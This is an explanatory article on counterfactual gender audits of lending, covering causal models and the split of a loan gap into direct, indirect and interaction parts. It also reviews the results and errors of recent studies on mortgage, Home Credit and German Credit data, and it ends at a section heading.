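# Total, direct and indirect effects of gender on loan terms: what counterfactual audits of lending measure

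## The question a gender audit of lending asks

Women often receive smaller loans than men, and they also tend to have lower recorded incomes. A gender audit of lending tries to establish how much of the difference in loans the lender causes. One recent kind, the counterfactual audit, estimates the loan each borrower would have received if their gender were different. It then splits the change into the part that comes from gender itself and the part that comes through income, employment and other things the lender considers.

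American mortgages illustrate the difficulty. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, combined federal disclosure data on 2018 home loans, which include the borrower's gender, with records from the mortgage company Freddie Mac, which include credit scores and later repayment. Their sample has 9,195 loans to borrowers with a recorded gender. The women owed $192,509 on average and the men $223,060, an observed gap of about $30,500, or 14% of the men's figure. The women's average recorded income was about a third lower, though a few very high incomes make that average unreliable. Credit scores were almost the same (743 and 744), and about 93% of each group never fell 90 days behind on payments.

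These averages can be used to support opposite conclusions. Someone defending the banks can point out that the income gap is bigger than the loan gap, and that the women paid a slightly lower interest rate. A critic can answer that women with the same credit scores, who repaid just as reliably, got smaller loans. The women also borrowed a smaller share of their homes' value (65% against 70%), perhaps because banks set a lower limit for them or because they had larger deposits. The averages also don't show how much anyone asked to borrow.

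Statistical adjustment is of limited help. Blascak and Tranfaglia (2023), in *Gender Differences in Credit Card Limits*, studied about a million Americans who had taken out a mortgage on their own. After adjusting for income, credit score, location and demographic characteristics, they found that men's total credit card limits were about $1,300 (roughly 4%) higher on average. At the median, however, women had slightly higher limits, and the average gap came mostly from men with very high limits. Blascak and Tranfaglia make no causal claim, because a person's total limit builds up over years and depends on both what banks offer and what the person wants.

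### What an approval audit leaves out

Much research on fair lending treats the bank's decision as a yes or a no and compares approval rates. But a lender that approves a loan also sets its terms: the amount, duration, instalment and interest rate. Majumdar, Kanubala and colleagues developed a counterfactual audit of these terms in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2026). They argue that the terms should be central to a fairness analysis because the lender controls them and they affect whether the borrower can repay.

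A lender can approve women and men equally and still give them unequal terms. Agier and Szafarz (2013), in *Microfinance and Gender*, examined 34,000 applications to a Brazilian microfinance institution, which makes small loans to people ordinary banks rarely serve. They found no gender bias in refusals but did find a "glass ceiling" on loan size, with women's loans falling further behind men's the larger the borrower's project was.

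A bank in Peru allows a sharper comparison because loan officers decided some applications and a test score decided others. Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega (2026), in *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*, studied small-business owners who applied in 2012 and 2013. Where loan officers decided, women were as likely as men to get an offer, but the loans they took out were 61% smaller than those of men with similar backgrounds. That figure includes borrowing from any lender in the six months after the application, so it reflects more than the decisions of this bank's staff. Where a psychometric test score determined both approval and loan size, the gender gap in loan size was not statistically significant.

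The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in *Discriminatory Lending*, in which Brock and De Haas (2023) gave 334 loan officers in Turkey real past applications and randomly varied the applicant's gender. The officers approved men's and women's applications unconditionally at the same rate, but they were 26% more likely to require a guarantor, someone who takes on legal responsibility for the debt, when the same application appeared to come from a woman. Differences in income or in what women ask for cannot explain this, since the applications were otherwise identical. The result does not show whether gender affects loan size. In an earlier version of the study, Brock and De Haas (2021) explain that conditions like this are hard to detect because an officer can put credit out of a woman's reach without rejecting her.

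Approval rates also leave out people who never apply. *Women-Led Firms' Access to Bank Credit* (2025), a Banque de France working paper, found that women-led firms in France were 12% to 26% less likely than men-led firms to apply for bank credit, depending on the type of loan. Women-led firms that did apply were not significantly more or less likely to be rejected.

An auditor could compare average loan terms as well as average approvals, but this runs into the mortgage problem again. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that a high interest rate for one group may simply reflect its creditworthiness. The usual remedy is regression, a statistical method that compares people who are alike on the recorded risk factors. But if the lender's software never receives the applicant's gender, an auditor who adjusts for everything the software does receive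 will find no effect of gender, even if the software systematically misjudges women. Coots and colleagues audited an online lender whose model excluded gender, yet the lender's loans to women earned 9.1% a year against 8.3% for loans to men (the lender estimated gender from first names). They trace the difference in part to a risk model that overestimated how risky women were.

US law has separate terms for the two possibilities. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as gender. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification.

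### Gender, covariates, loan terms and outcome

The counterfactual audit begins by sorting the entries in a loan record into gender, covariates, loan terms and outcome. The covariates are what the lender sees about the applicant apart from gender. Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues give salary, savings and employment history as examples in the 2025 preprint of their paper. They call the loan terms "treatment decisions", a phrase with no special connection to disparate treatment. The outcome is what happens after the lender sets the terms, such as repayment or default.

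A causal graph is a diagram of these variables in which an arrow from one to another means that the first may influence the second. Here, no arrows point to gender. Arrows go from gender to the covariates, the loan terms and the outcome. Arrows also go from the covariates to the loan terms and the outcome, and from the loan terms to the outcome.

Gender can therefore affect a loan by two routes. If a loan officer reads two identical files and offers the woman less, the effect is direct. If women earn less and the bank lends in proportion to income, the effect is indirect, through the covariate income. Leaving an arrow or a variable out of the causal graph is a stronger assumption than including an arrow, because an included arrow's estimated strength can still be zero. Family wealth, for example, might raise both a person's savings and the amount a bank will lend them. If the records omit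 family wealth, it is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded shared cause that makes one variable look like a cause of another.

Much earlier work did not distinguish covariates from loan terms. Kanubala, Valera and Gupta (2024), in *Fairness Beyond Binary Decisions*, contrast two graphs. The conventional one groups the loan's amount and duration with the applicant's income and education, as though all of them described the applicant. The other places the loan terms between the applicant and the outcome. An auditor who uses the first graph cannot see that the bank gave women and men different terms. Kanubala and colleagues also describe the risk of a vicious circle, in which a bank that considers a group risky may offer it terms that are harder to repay, and the resulting defaults then seem to confirm the bank's opinion.

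Real records do not always separate facts about the borrower from the terms of the loan. Fang and colleagues predict default from features that include the borrower's credit score and income and the loan's balance and interest rate. They also use the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan divided by the value of the house, and the debt-to-income ratio, which in mortgage lending normally includes payments on the new loan. Both ratios combine facts about the borrower with loan terms, so an auditor who treats them as covariates attributes part of the bank's decision to the borrower.

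### Changing one borrower's gender

A causal graph shows which variables may affect which, but not by how much. A structural causal model adds a rule for each variable that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a personal factor, which stands for everything unrecorded about that individual. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual causes, and recomputes the variables that depend on it.

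An invented bank is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that women's incomes start from a base of $40,000 and men's from a base of $50,000, and that each person's own circumstances add something or take something away. The bank lends according to this rule:

loan = 3 × income + $5,000 if the borrower is a man + a personal factor

A woman earning $46,000 has a loan of $140,000. An auditor takes three steps to find the loan she would have had as a man. The steps come from the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl.

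1. Infer her unobserved factors. Her income is $6,000 above the base for women. Three times her income is $138,000, so her loan is $2,000 more than the rule alone would give. (The technical name for this step is abduction.)
2. Change her gender in the model from woman to man, and leave the two personal factors as they are.
3. Recompute everything that follows. Her income becomes $50,000 plus $6,000, or $56,000. Her loan becomes $168,000 plus $5,000 plus $2,000, or $175,000.

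She would have received $35,000 more. This figure is specific to her because it keeps whatever set her apart from other women. A man with no personal factors would earn $50,000 in this model and borrow $155,000. It is an assumption that her advantage would also have been worth $6,000 in a man's career, and no loan record can confirm it directly. In a real audit, the rules are unknown too, and the auditor has to estimate them from past loans.

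The auditor can also change her gender while holding her income at $46,000. The loan is then $145,000, which is $5,000 more than she got. The total effect of gender on her loan is $35,000, the direct effect is $5,000, and the indirect effect, which runs through income, is $30,000.

*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) describes changing only the gender entry in each file as a naive counterfactual, because much of the rest of the file is also related to gender. Some kinds of job, for instance, employ mostly women or mostly men. The paper instead matches each applicant with a real person from the other group who has comparable finances. It does not claim that such a match shows what gender caused.

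People disagree about which of the three amounts, if any, measures discrimination. Some count the total effect of $35,000, because she would have had the larger loan as a man, even though most of the shortfall came through her salary. Others count only the direct effect of $5,000, because they think a bank should answer for its own use of gender but not for the wages employers pay. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, finds this standard in US employment law, citing a court that considered whether an employer would have acted the same had the employee's sex been different and everything else the same. A third view is that the bank must justify each covariate separately. Relying on income might then be acceptable if income predicts repayment, while penalizing a career break might not be. A fourth view is that the split does not measure discrimination at all, because a person's gender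 is too closely tied to the rest of her life for anyone to change it and hold everything else fixed.

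## How the gap is split into total, direct and indirect effects

At the invented bank, the direct effect of $5,000 and the indirect effect of $30,000 add up to the total effect of $35,000 because the bank gives every man the same extra $5,000, whatever he earns. If the bank instead gave men a higher multiple of their income, the two effects would no longer add up to the total, and an auditor would have two defensible figures for the direct effect.

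### Definitions for one borrower

Let G stand for gender, with 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. X(g) is the set of covariates a particular borrower would have if their gender were g. Z(g, x) is the loan they would get if their gender were g and their covariates were x. Both keep the borrower's personal factors as they are. A woman's actual loan is then Z(0, X(0)), and for her the effects are:

- Total effect = Z(1, X(1)) − Z(0, X(0))
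- Direct effect = Z(1, X(0)) − Z(0, X(0))
- Indirect effect = Z(0, X(1)) − Z(0, X(0))

Majumdar and colleagues use the first two definitions in their 2026 paper, where they call the effects "total treatment disparity" and "direct treatment disparity". They average each effect over the women in the data, all of whom had loans approved, and then do the same for the men with the 0s and 1s swapped. They also explain how to compute Z(0, X(1)), the loan on which the indirect effect depends, but they don't define an indirect disparity.

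Pearl calls a direct effect of this kind "natural", because each borrower keeps the covariates they actually have. For a "controlled" direct effect, everyone is assigned the same covariates. For example, an auditor could compare what the bank would lend to a woman and to a man who both earn $100,000, even if few of its customers earn that much.

The indirect effect is the hardest of the three to picture because it combines two things that never occur together: a lender who sees a woman, and the income she would have had as a man. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes nested expressions like this as involving several worlds at once. The direct effect is easier to picture because the woman's real income is in her file, and the only unknown is how the lender would respond to the same file from a man. Brock and De Haas tested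 something close to this in Turkey by varying the gender on real loan applications. No experiment could test the indirect effect on an individual woman in this way, because nobody can give her the career she would have had as a man.

### When the parts do not add up

Suppose a second bank lends according to the following rule, with all amounts in thousands of dollars:

income: X = 50 + 10G

loan: Z = 20 + 2G + 3X + 0.2GX

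The last term means the bank lends women 3 times their income and men 3.2 times. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out personal factors, so every woman earns 50 and every man earns 60. A woman's loan is 20 + 150, or 170. The table gives her loan under each combination of gender and income.

| | Income of 50 (her own) | Income of 60 (hers as a man) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank treats her as a woman | 170 | 200 |
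| Bank treats her as a man | 182 | 214 |

The total effect is 214 − 170, or 44. The direct effect at her own income is 182 − 170, or 12. The indirect effect, with the bank still treating her as a woman, is 200 − 170, or 30. The direct and indirect effects add up to 42. The remaining 2 is the interaction, which is the extra 0.2 in the men's multiple applied to the extra 10 of income. It appears only when her gender and her income both change, so it belongs to neither effect alone.

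An auditor can make the direct and indirect effects add up to the total by changing gender and income one at a time. Changing her gender first adds 12, and then changing her income adds 32. Changing her income first adds 30, and then changing her gender adds 14. Both pairs sum to 44, but gender accounts for 27% of the total in the first order and 32% in the second. The auditor can't use the bank's records to choose between the orders, because the bank behaves identically in both calculations. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) makes the general point that the split is not unique once a model contains an interaction.

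The difference between 12 and 14 is small, but the order can matter much more. A bank might give men an extra $20,000 only if they earn more than $55,000. For a woman who earns $50,000 and would earn $60,000 as a man, the direct effect is then zero at an income of $50,000 and $20,000 at an income of $60,000. Pearl gives a similar medical example, in which a drug works only with aspirin and the patient takes aspirin only when she is on the drug. If her aspirin is held at its usual level of zero, the drug has no direct effect.

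Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, report a more extreme case from a simulation of yes-or-no decisions. Changing only the protected trait lowered the chance of a yes by about 81 percentage points, and changing only the intermediate variables lowered it by about 80. Changing both together left the chance almost unchanged. The two separate effects add up to a fall of about 161 points, which is impossible because a probability can't fall by more than 100.

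Researchers on the lending audit have used both orders. In their 2024 abstract, Kanubala and colleagues changed the covariates first and measured the direct effect at the counterfactual covariates. At the second bank, this would give a direct effect of 14 and an indirect effect of 30, which sum to the total by construction. In the 2026 paper, Majumdar and colleagues measured the direct effect at the borrower's actual covariates, which would give 12 at the same bank. The order did not affect the 2024 results, because that analysis used a linear model without interactions. The 2026 analysis used a more flexible model that can capture interactions, so its direct effects are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

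The order also matters when finding the indirect effect by subtraction. At the second bank, subtracting the 2026 direct effect from the total gives 32, while the indirect effect as defined above is 30. Epidemiologists call the 30 a "pure" indirect effect and the 32 a "total" indirect effect, as Didden (2024) explains in *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework*. Didden adds that the literature usually defines the "natural indirect effect" as the version that gives 32. Pearl used the same term for the version that gives 30.

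The woman would gain 12 if the bank treated her as a man and nothing else changed. If women's incomes rose to match men's and the bank kept its present rule, the gap would shrink by 30, to 14. The 12 is the better figure for an audit of how a lender treats its present customers, partly because an experiment with real files could check it. An auditor can account for the whole gap by reporting the 12, the 30 and the interaction of 2.

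Interaction also makes the results for women and men differ. A man at the second bank who earns 60 would lose 14 if the bank treated him as a woman, while a woman who earns 50 would gain only 12 if it treated her as a man. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the total effect is 30 − (−14), or 44. In a linear model without interactions, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

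### Means and medians

Majumdar and colleagues define their effects as means over borrowers, but their tables report medians. A few very large loans cannot dominate a median. Unlike means, however, the median direct and indirect effects need not add up to the median total effect, even when there is no interaction. The next table gives invented effects for three women, in thousands of dollars.

| | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
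|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Second woman | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third woman | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Mean | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 11 |

The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect for each woman, so their means sum to the mean total effect. The median direct and indirect effects sum to 4, while the median total effect is 11, because the woman at the median of one column may not be at the median of another. Subtracting the median direct effect from the median total effect gives 9, which is neither the mean nor the median of the indirect effects. The mortgage table's caption, "Disparity in median U.S.D. ($)", could also refer to a difference between two medians, which can differ from the median of the differences.

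The mean total effect can be zero even when gender strongly affects every woman's loan terms. For example, the mean is zero if half the women would gain $20,000 as men and the other half would lose $20,000.

### The observed gap and the total effect

At the second bank, the observed gap between women's and men's loans is $44,000, the same as the total effect. The two differ when something that gender does not cause affects loans and varies between women and men. Suppose the bank also lends an extra $1,000 for each year of age, and its male borrowers are six years older on average. The observed gap is then $50,000, but the total effect is still $44,000 because changing a woman's gender would not make her older.

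Zhang and Bareinboim call the remaining 6 the spurious effect, which is the difference between what the men would borrow if they were women (176) and what the women actually borrow (170). Their "causal explanation formula" splits an observed gap into spurious, indirect and direct parts, which here are 6, 30 and 14. The direct part is 14 because the formula measures it for the men, as the amount they would lose if the bank treated them as women.

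A spurious effect can account for an entire gap. In an example from Zhang and Bareinboim, a company hires only highly educated people, who are less likely to be religious in its society. The company therefore hires non-believers at a higher rate than believers, even though belief has no effect on anyone's chances. A spurious effect can also cancel out a total effect, leaving no observed gap. In a hypothetical example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a school system fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and the same share of those with strong ones. Weak classes are more common in poor neighborhoods, where the system rarely fires anyone. The system would fire 13% of teachers if they all had weak classes and about 4% if they all had strong ones, so the total effect is about 9 percentage points.

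In the causal graph for the lending audit, no arrows point to gender, and Majumdar and colleagues treat gender and other protected traits, such as age, as independent of one another. These assumptions rule out a spurious effect. If they hold, the mean total effect equals the difference between women's and men's average loans, which can be calculated without a causal model. The model is needed only to estimate effects for individual borrowers and to split the total effect into direct and indirect effects. If the model's mean total effect differs noticeably from the plain difference in averages, either the model fits badly or the assumptions are wrong. The independence assumption could well be wrong for age, because a bank's files cover only people who applied and got a loan, and the women among them may be younger or older than the men.

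### The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition

Economists split gaps between groups long before these causal definitions existed. Their usual method is the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which statistical offices also apply to the gender pay gap. As Didden describes it, the analyst fits a separate linear regression for each group. The "explained" part of the gap comes from differences in the groups' average characteristics, and the "unexplained" part comes from differences in how those characteristics relate to pay.

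If borrowers at the second bank had varied incomes, with the same averages as before, the regressions would recover the bank's rule for each group:

women: loan = 20 + 3 × income

men: loan = 22 + 3.2 × income

The average incomes are 50 and 60. At the women's rate, the income difference explains 3 × 10 = 30 of the gap and leaves 14 unexplained. At the men's rate, it explains 3.2 × 10 = 32 and leaves 12. Changing gender and income in different orders gave the same pairs of numbers. An economist choosing which group's regression to use is therefore making the same choice as an auditor deciding whether to change gender or income first.

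*A New Causal Decomposition Paradigm towards Health Equity* (2022) notes that its causal decomposition reduces to Oaxaca-Blinder when the linear equations are structural, meaning that they describe how the outcome comes about rather than just summarize a pattern. For loans, this requires that the bank's rule be linear in the covariates and that no hidden confounder link the covariates to the loan. There must also be no spurious effect, because the regression method splits the whole observed gap into two parts and would count the portion due to age in one of them. Interactions between the group and the covariates are allowed, and *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) includes them in its causal versions of the method.

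A problem also arises when the analyst omits a variable that gender influences and that affects both a covariate and the loan. Career breaks are a likely example. If women take more of them, and a break both lowers a person's income and makes the bank cautious, a regression on income alone will confuse the break's effect through income with its effect through the bank's caution. Didden points out that this problem can persist even in a well-run randomized experiment.

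Majumdar and colleagues reduce the danger by treating all the covariates as a single block. They do not need to know whether career breaks affect income or the other way round, provided that the block includes everything the lender used. However, the method gives only one indirect effect for the whole block. Separate figures for income, savings and employment would require further assumptions about how the covariates affect one another. Pearl showed that data cannot always determine the effect along one particular path through several variables, even when there are no hidden confounders.

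Didden's own study of pay in western Germany estimates that the observed gap in the logarithm of hourly wages would shrink by up to 86% if women and men had the same distribution of ten characteristics, including education, work experience and full-time employment. This kind of estimate, called an interventional effect, is more modest because it doesn't describe what any individual woman would earn as a man. At the second bank, the equivalent estimate would be that giving women the men's incomes would cut the gap from 44 to 14, but this would not provide a figure for an individual borrower. An interventional effect can also be misleading as a measure of an indirect effect, because it can differ from zero even when no individual experiences an indirect effect.

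### Estimating counterfactual loans with a neural network

Majumdar and colleagues estimate a real bank's rule with a causal normalizing flow, a type of neural network that Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera developed for questions about cause and effect (*Causal normalizing flows*, 2023). The network converts each borrower's record into a list of numbers that play the role of the personal factors. It can also run in reverse, converting such a list back into a record. Training adjusts the network until the records it would produce are distributed like the real ones.

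The auditor has to supply the causal order: gender first, then the covariates, then the loan terms, then the outcome. Each variable may depend on earlier variables but not on later ones. The auditor does not have to specify which of these possible dependencies exist.

The method works only if the conversion is invertible, so that each record corresponds to exactly one list of factors. *Causal Autoregressive Flows* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) identifies this property as the reason such networks can answer counterfactual questions. Without it, the first of Pearl's three steps would fail. If a bank rounded every loan to the nearest $50,000, for instance, women with quite different personal factors would have identical loans, and the auditor could not work out each woman's factors from her record.

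These networks also assume that a higher personal factor always means a higher value of the variable. With income as the only covariate, this means a woman would have the same income rank among men, if she were a man, as she has among women. For example, a woman who earns more than 70% of women would earn more than 70% of men. That is a reasonable guess, but loan records cannot confirm it, just as they could not confirm the $6,000 advantage at the first bank.

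Javaloy and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If two models of this type imply the same distribution of records, their personal factors can differ only in how each one is labeled. A woman's income factor might be $6,000 above the base in one model and a percentile in another, but both models would give her the same counterfactual income. The theorem assumes that the relationships are smooth and invertible, that no variable causes itself through a loop, and that there are no hidden confounders. It also assumes that the model matches the true distribution perfectly. Javaloy and colleagues acknowledge that limited data and imperfect training can prevent this.

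To compute the total effect, the auditor follows Pearl's three steps and changes only the value for gender. The direct effect is harder to compute, because the auditor must change the applicant's gender and also undo the resulting change in her covariates. The original method handles only one change at a time, so Majumdar and colleagues set out a new procedure in the 2025 preprint. For the woman at the second bank, it works as follows.

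1. Convert her actual record into factors. Her income factor and her loan factor are both 0, since she is typical of the bank's female borrowers. Keep the loan factor for later.
2. Change her gender to male and compute the full counterfactual record, which has an income of 60 and a loan of 214. Convert this record too, and keep its number for gender.
3. Put her real income of 50 back into the counterfactual record and convert it again. The income factor is now −10, because a man who earns 50 is 10 below the base for men. Keep this factor.
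4. Combine the male number for gender, the income factor of −10 and the original loan factor of 0. Convert the list back into a record. The loan is 182, which is 12 more than she received.

The pseudocode in the preprint differs from this in one detail. Its first step converts the counterfactual record, although the formula in the main text uses the factors of the actual record. This slip would be harmless in a perfectly invertible model, because the two records would have the same loan factor, but rounding can make the factors differ.

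Rounding is needed because many covariates are categories, such as type of job, while the network needs continuous numbers. Javaloy and colleagues add random noise between 0 and 1 to each category's number and treat the whole-number part of the result as the category. Majumdar and colleagues assign a number to every category. Whenever they set a category to a new value, they force the value into the valid range and round it down, so a job coded as 3.9 becomes job 3. This is sensible for ordered categories like levels of education, but types of job have no natural order, and renumbering them could change which job the model predicts a woman would have had as a man. This problem can affect the total and indirect effects, but it affects the direct effect much less because the direct effect keeps her actual job.

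### A check on synthetic loans

The true effects in real data are unknown, so Majumdar and colleagues also generated synthetic loans from equations they wrote. Each synthetic applicant has a gender, an age, an education level, an income and savings, and each loan has an amount and a duration. The equations favor women, who get larger and longer loans. One dataset of 5,000 loans is balanced between women and men and between repayment and default. Another of the same size has more men and more defaults. The table compares the true median effects with the network's estimates, in the units of the simulation.

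| Dataset and change | Effect | Amount: true | Amount: estimated | Duration: true | Duration: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, women to men | Total | −1.95 | −1.91 | −4.94 | −4.44 |
| | Direct | −2.00 | −1.62 | −5.00 | −4.25 |
| Balanced, men to women | Total | +1.95 | +2.14 | +4.95 | +4.64 |
| | Direct | +2.00 | +1.90 | +5.00 | +4.05 |
| Unbalanced, women to men | Total | −1.95 | −1.92 | −4.95 | −4.61 |
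| | Direct | −2.00 | −1.55 | −5.00 | −3.75 |
| Unbalanced, men to women | Total | +1.95 | +2.00 | +4.95 | +4.69 |
| | Direct | +2.00 | +2.21 | +5.00 | +5.45 |

The estimated total effects are all within about 10% of the true values. The estimated direct effects are off by 5% to 25% and are too small in six of the eight cases. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the method is robust and reliable. The results support this for the total effect and the sign of the direct effect, but much less for the split between direct and indirect effects.

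In these equations almost all of gender's influence on the loan is direct. The true indirect effect of changing women to men is only +0.05 for the loan amount. Subtracting the true medians is safe here because the direct effect is the same for everyone. The estimates for the balanced data imply an indirect effect of roughly −0.29, which has the wrong sign and is several times too large in magnitude. The sign is wrong in three of the four comparisons for loan amount. An error of this size would matter less in data where the indirect effect is large, but the simulation does not include such data.

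The equations for the loan terms also contain no interaction between gender and the covariates, so the choice of order that gave 12 or 14 at the second bank makes no difference here. The simulation has no hidden confounders, so its errors come only from estimation. With real loans, hidden confounders could add to these errors, and one of the audit's real datasets, German Credit, has only 1,000 loans.

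## What the split found in four lending datasets

Majumdar and colleagues applied their method to mortgages in New York, mortgages in Texas, consumer loans from the lender Home Credit, and German Credit, a set of bank loans from the 1970s. In the first three datasets, women borrowed less than they would have as men, and most or all of the difference in loan size came through the covariates. In German Credit, about half or more of the difference appears to be a direct effect of gender, but the column that supposedly records gender is faulty, so nobody can tell which borrowers were women.

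### The datasets and the test loans

| Dataset | Records | Covariates | Loan terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York mortgages | 166,637 | 12 | Amount, preapproval | Applicant accepted the loan or not |
| Texas mortgages | 399,354 | 12 | Amount, preapproval | Applicant accepted the loan or not |
| Home Credit | 98,859 | 9 | Amount, instalment | Borrower repaid or not |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 15 | Amount, duration, instalment rate | Borrower repaid or not |

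The mortgage records are from 2017 and come from the reports that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. In their 2025 preprint, Majumdar and colleagues kept only approved applications and removed the information about co-applicants, so a mortgage that a couple took out together may count as a man's or a woman's depending on whose name came first on the form.

The Home Credit data come from a Kaggle data science competition. Majumdar and colleagues chose features that an earlier project had found useful for predicting repayment, and they dropped every record with a missing value. The covariates include education, length of employment, the price of the goods the loan pays for, and three scores from outside sources. They also include the borrower's type of income but not the amount.

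The preprint describes randomly splitting each dataset into 80% for training the network, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The 2026 paper reports effects for the test records, which on this split would number about 39,900 in Texas, 16,700 in New York, 9,900 for Home Credit and 100 for German Credit. The German test set must have been larger. According to the paper, 12.33% of the men in it who defaulted would have repaid on the terms they would have had as women. That percentage requires at least 73 male defaulters, but a random tenth of German Credit would contain only about 30 defaulters, men and women combined.

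All effects from these two versions of the audit are medians. A positive effect for women means that they would have received more as men.

### Mortgages in New York and Texas

In New York, changing women to men had a total effect of about $30,000 on the amount borrowed and a direct effect of about $7,000. In Texas, the total effect was $19,000 and the direct effect was $3,000. Changing men to women had similar effects in the opposite direction. Men in New York would have borrowed $30,000 less as women, or $6,000 less if their covariates had stayed the same. In Texas, the figures were $20,000 and $4,000.

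The preprint's results, given to the nearest $10, are almost identical. In those figures, the direct effect is 20% to 23% of the total effect in New York and 14% to 18% in Texas. Subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves about $23,000 in New York and $17,000 in Texas for the covariates. This is only a rough guide because the figures are medians.

The split depends on how accurately the network estimated the direct effect. Its errors on the synthetic loans reached 25%, but the direct and total effects were almost equal there, so that test can't show which of the two the errors grow with. In New York, an error of 25% would be less than $2,000 if it grows with the direct effect and $7,500 if it grows with the total. The larger error would be enough to reduce the direct effect to nothing or to double it. Even if the direct effect were doubled, more than half of the gap would come through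 the covariates.

Majumdar and colleagues call the direct disparity in these mortgages "minimal". At $7,000, it is small compared with the total effect but a lot of money to a home buyer, and across thousands of borrowers it would be serious if the lenders caused it. The figure doesn't show that they did, because men and women may have asked for different amounts. Majumdar and colleagues also estimate that women would have accepted the larger loans about as often as they accepted the actual ones.

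### Opposite signs at Home Credit

Home Credit's records include the loan amount and the annuity, which is the regular instalment. The effects below are in Indian rupees.

| | Amount: total | Amount: direct | Annuity: total | Annuity: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women changed to men | +7,834 | −797 | +1,005 | +708 |
| Men changed to women | −6,779 | +857 | −957 | −605 |

Women would have borrowed 7,834 rupees more if they had been men, but 797 rupees less if they had been men and their covariates had stayed the same. Both results are possible because changes in the covariates can raise a loan by more than the direct effect lowers it.

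Suppose a lender offers 1.2 times the price of the goods a customer is buying, minus 800 rupees if the customer is a man. A woman buying an item for 100,000 rupees would borrow 120,000. If as a man she would have bought an item for 107,000 rupees, her loan would have been 128,400 minus 800, or 127,600. The total effect of changing her gender to male is +7,600 rupees, even though the lender favors women and the direct effect is −800.

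Something similar may well happen in the real data, because the price of the goods is one of the covariates. The direct effect compares a woman and a man buying goods at the same price, so their loan amounts can differ only a little. Most of the gap in loan amounts may therefore reflect what people were buying. The audit can't separate this from the influence of the other eight covariates, or show whether some women chose cheaper goods because they expected the lender to refuse a larger loan.

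The split for the instalment differs from the split for the amount, with the direct effect making up about 70% of the total effect for women and 63% for men. A customer's instalment depends on the duration and interest rate as well as the amount, so two people who buy the same item can have quite different instalments.

All of the effects on the loan amount are small relative to the loans. Majumdar and colleagues estimate the lender's average loss on women's loans at about 587,000 rupees, using a formula in which the loss can't exceed the amount lent. These loans must therefore average at least that much, so the total effect is at most 1.3% of the average loan and the direct effect at most 0.14%. The tables give no margins of error. The direct effect has the same sign in both versions of the paper and in both directions, but these checks use the same data and method, so they would share any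 systematic error.

The preprint misreads the direct effects. It states that "female applicants receive *lower loan amounts* but *higher annuities*" once the covariates are held fixed, and it suggests that women therefore pay higher interest rates. Its own table shows the reverse:

1. The direct effect on women's loan amounts is −817. This is the loan a woman would have had as a man with her own covariates, minus the loan she actually had. It is negative, so her actual loan was larger.
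2. The direct effect on women's annuities is +716. She would have paid more per instalment as a man, so her actual instalment was smaller.
3. The results for men agree. As women with the same covariates, men would have borrowed 758 rupees more and paid 595 rupees less per instalment.

Taken at face value, the direct effects favor women, who borrow slightly more and pay less per instalment. A larger loan with smaller instalments must have a longer duration, a lower interest rate or both. The Home Credit data contain neither the duration nor the rate, so an auditor can't tell which, but nothing in the table suggests that women pay higher rates. The preprint also suggests that banks may have adopted "affirmative" policies toward women, which fits the table much better.

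The 2026 paper leaves out the mistaken sentence but still concludes that women in both Home Credit and German Credit experience "negative treatment disparities". For Home Credit's loan amounts, this is true of the total effect but not the direct effect.

### The German Credit results

German Credit is the only dataset in which a large part of the effect on loan amount looks direct, and the only one that three versions of the analysis have covered. Kanubala and colleagues studied it with a linear model in 2024, and the preprint and the 2026 paper later used the neural network. The table gives the network's effects in Deutsche Marks and months. The linear model's effects are means on a different scale, so only its percentages can be compared with the network's.

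| Analysis | Amount: total | Amount: direct | Direct share | Duration: total | Duration: direct | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 paper, women to men | +272 | +133 | 49% | +1.15 | +0.42 | 37% |
| 2026 paper, men to women | −238 | −190 | 80% | −0.87 | −0.58 | 67% |
| 2025 preprint, women to men | +253 | +165 | 65% | +1.29 | +0.46 | 36% |
| 2025 preprint, men to women | −243 | −212 | 87% | −0.79 | −0.59 | 75% |
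| 2024 linear model | 0.232 | 0.174 | 75% | 0.162 | 0.068 | 42% |

In all five rows, men receive larger and longer loans, but the direct share of the difference varies. For the loan amount, it ranges from 49% to 87%, so someone could cite the same 1,000 loans as evidence that gender itself accounts for about half of the gap or for most of it.

Interaction between gender and the covariates could explain some of the difference between the women's and men's shares. It can't explain why the direct share for women fell from 65% in the preprint to 49% in the 2026 paper, since both figures describe the same quantity in the same dataset. That drop must come from the estimation or the choice of test loans. The two versions' figures are much closer for the mortgages, which have hundreds of thousands of records.

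The preprint also reports no total or direct effect on the instalment rate, but this is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it sounds. In German Credit, the instalment rate is the instalment as a percentage of the borrower's disposable income, not an interest rate, and the dataset records it only in bands. The median effect on a banded variable can be zero even if many borrowers would change bands.

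### Why German Credit cannot measure gender

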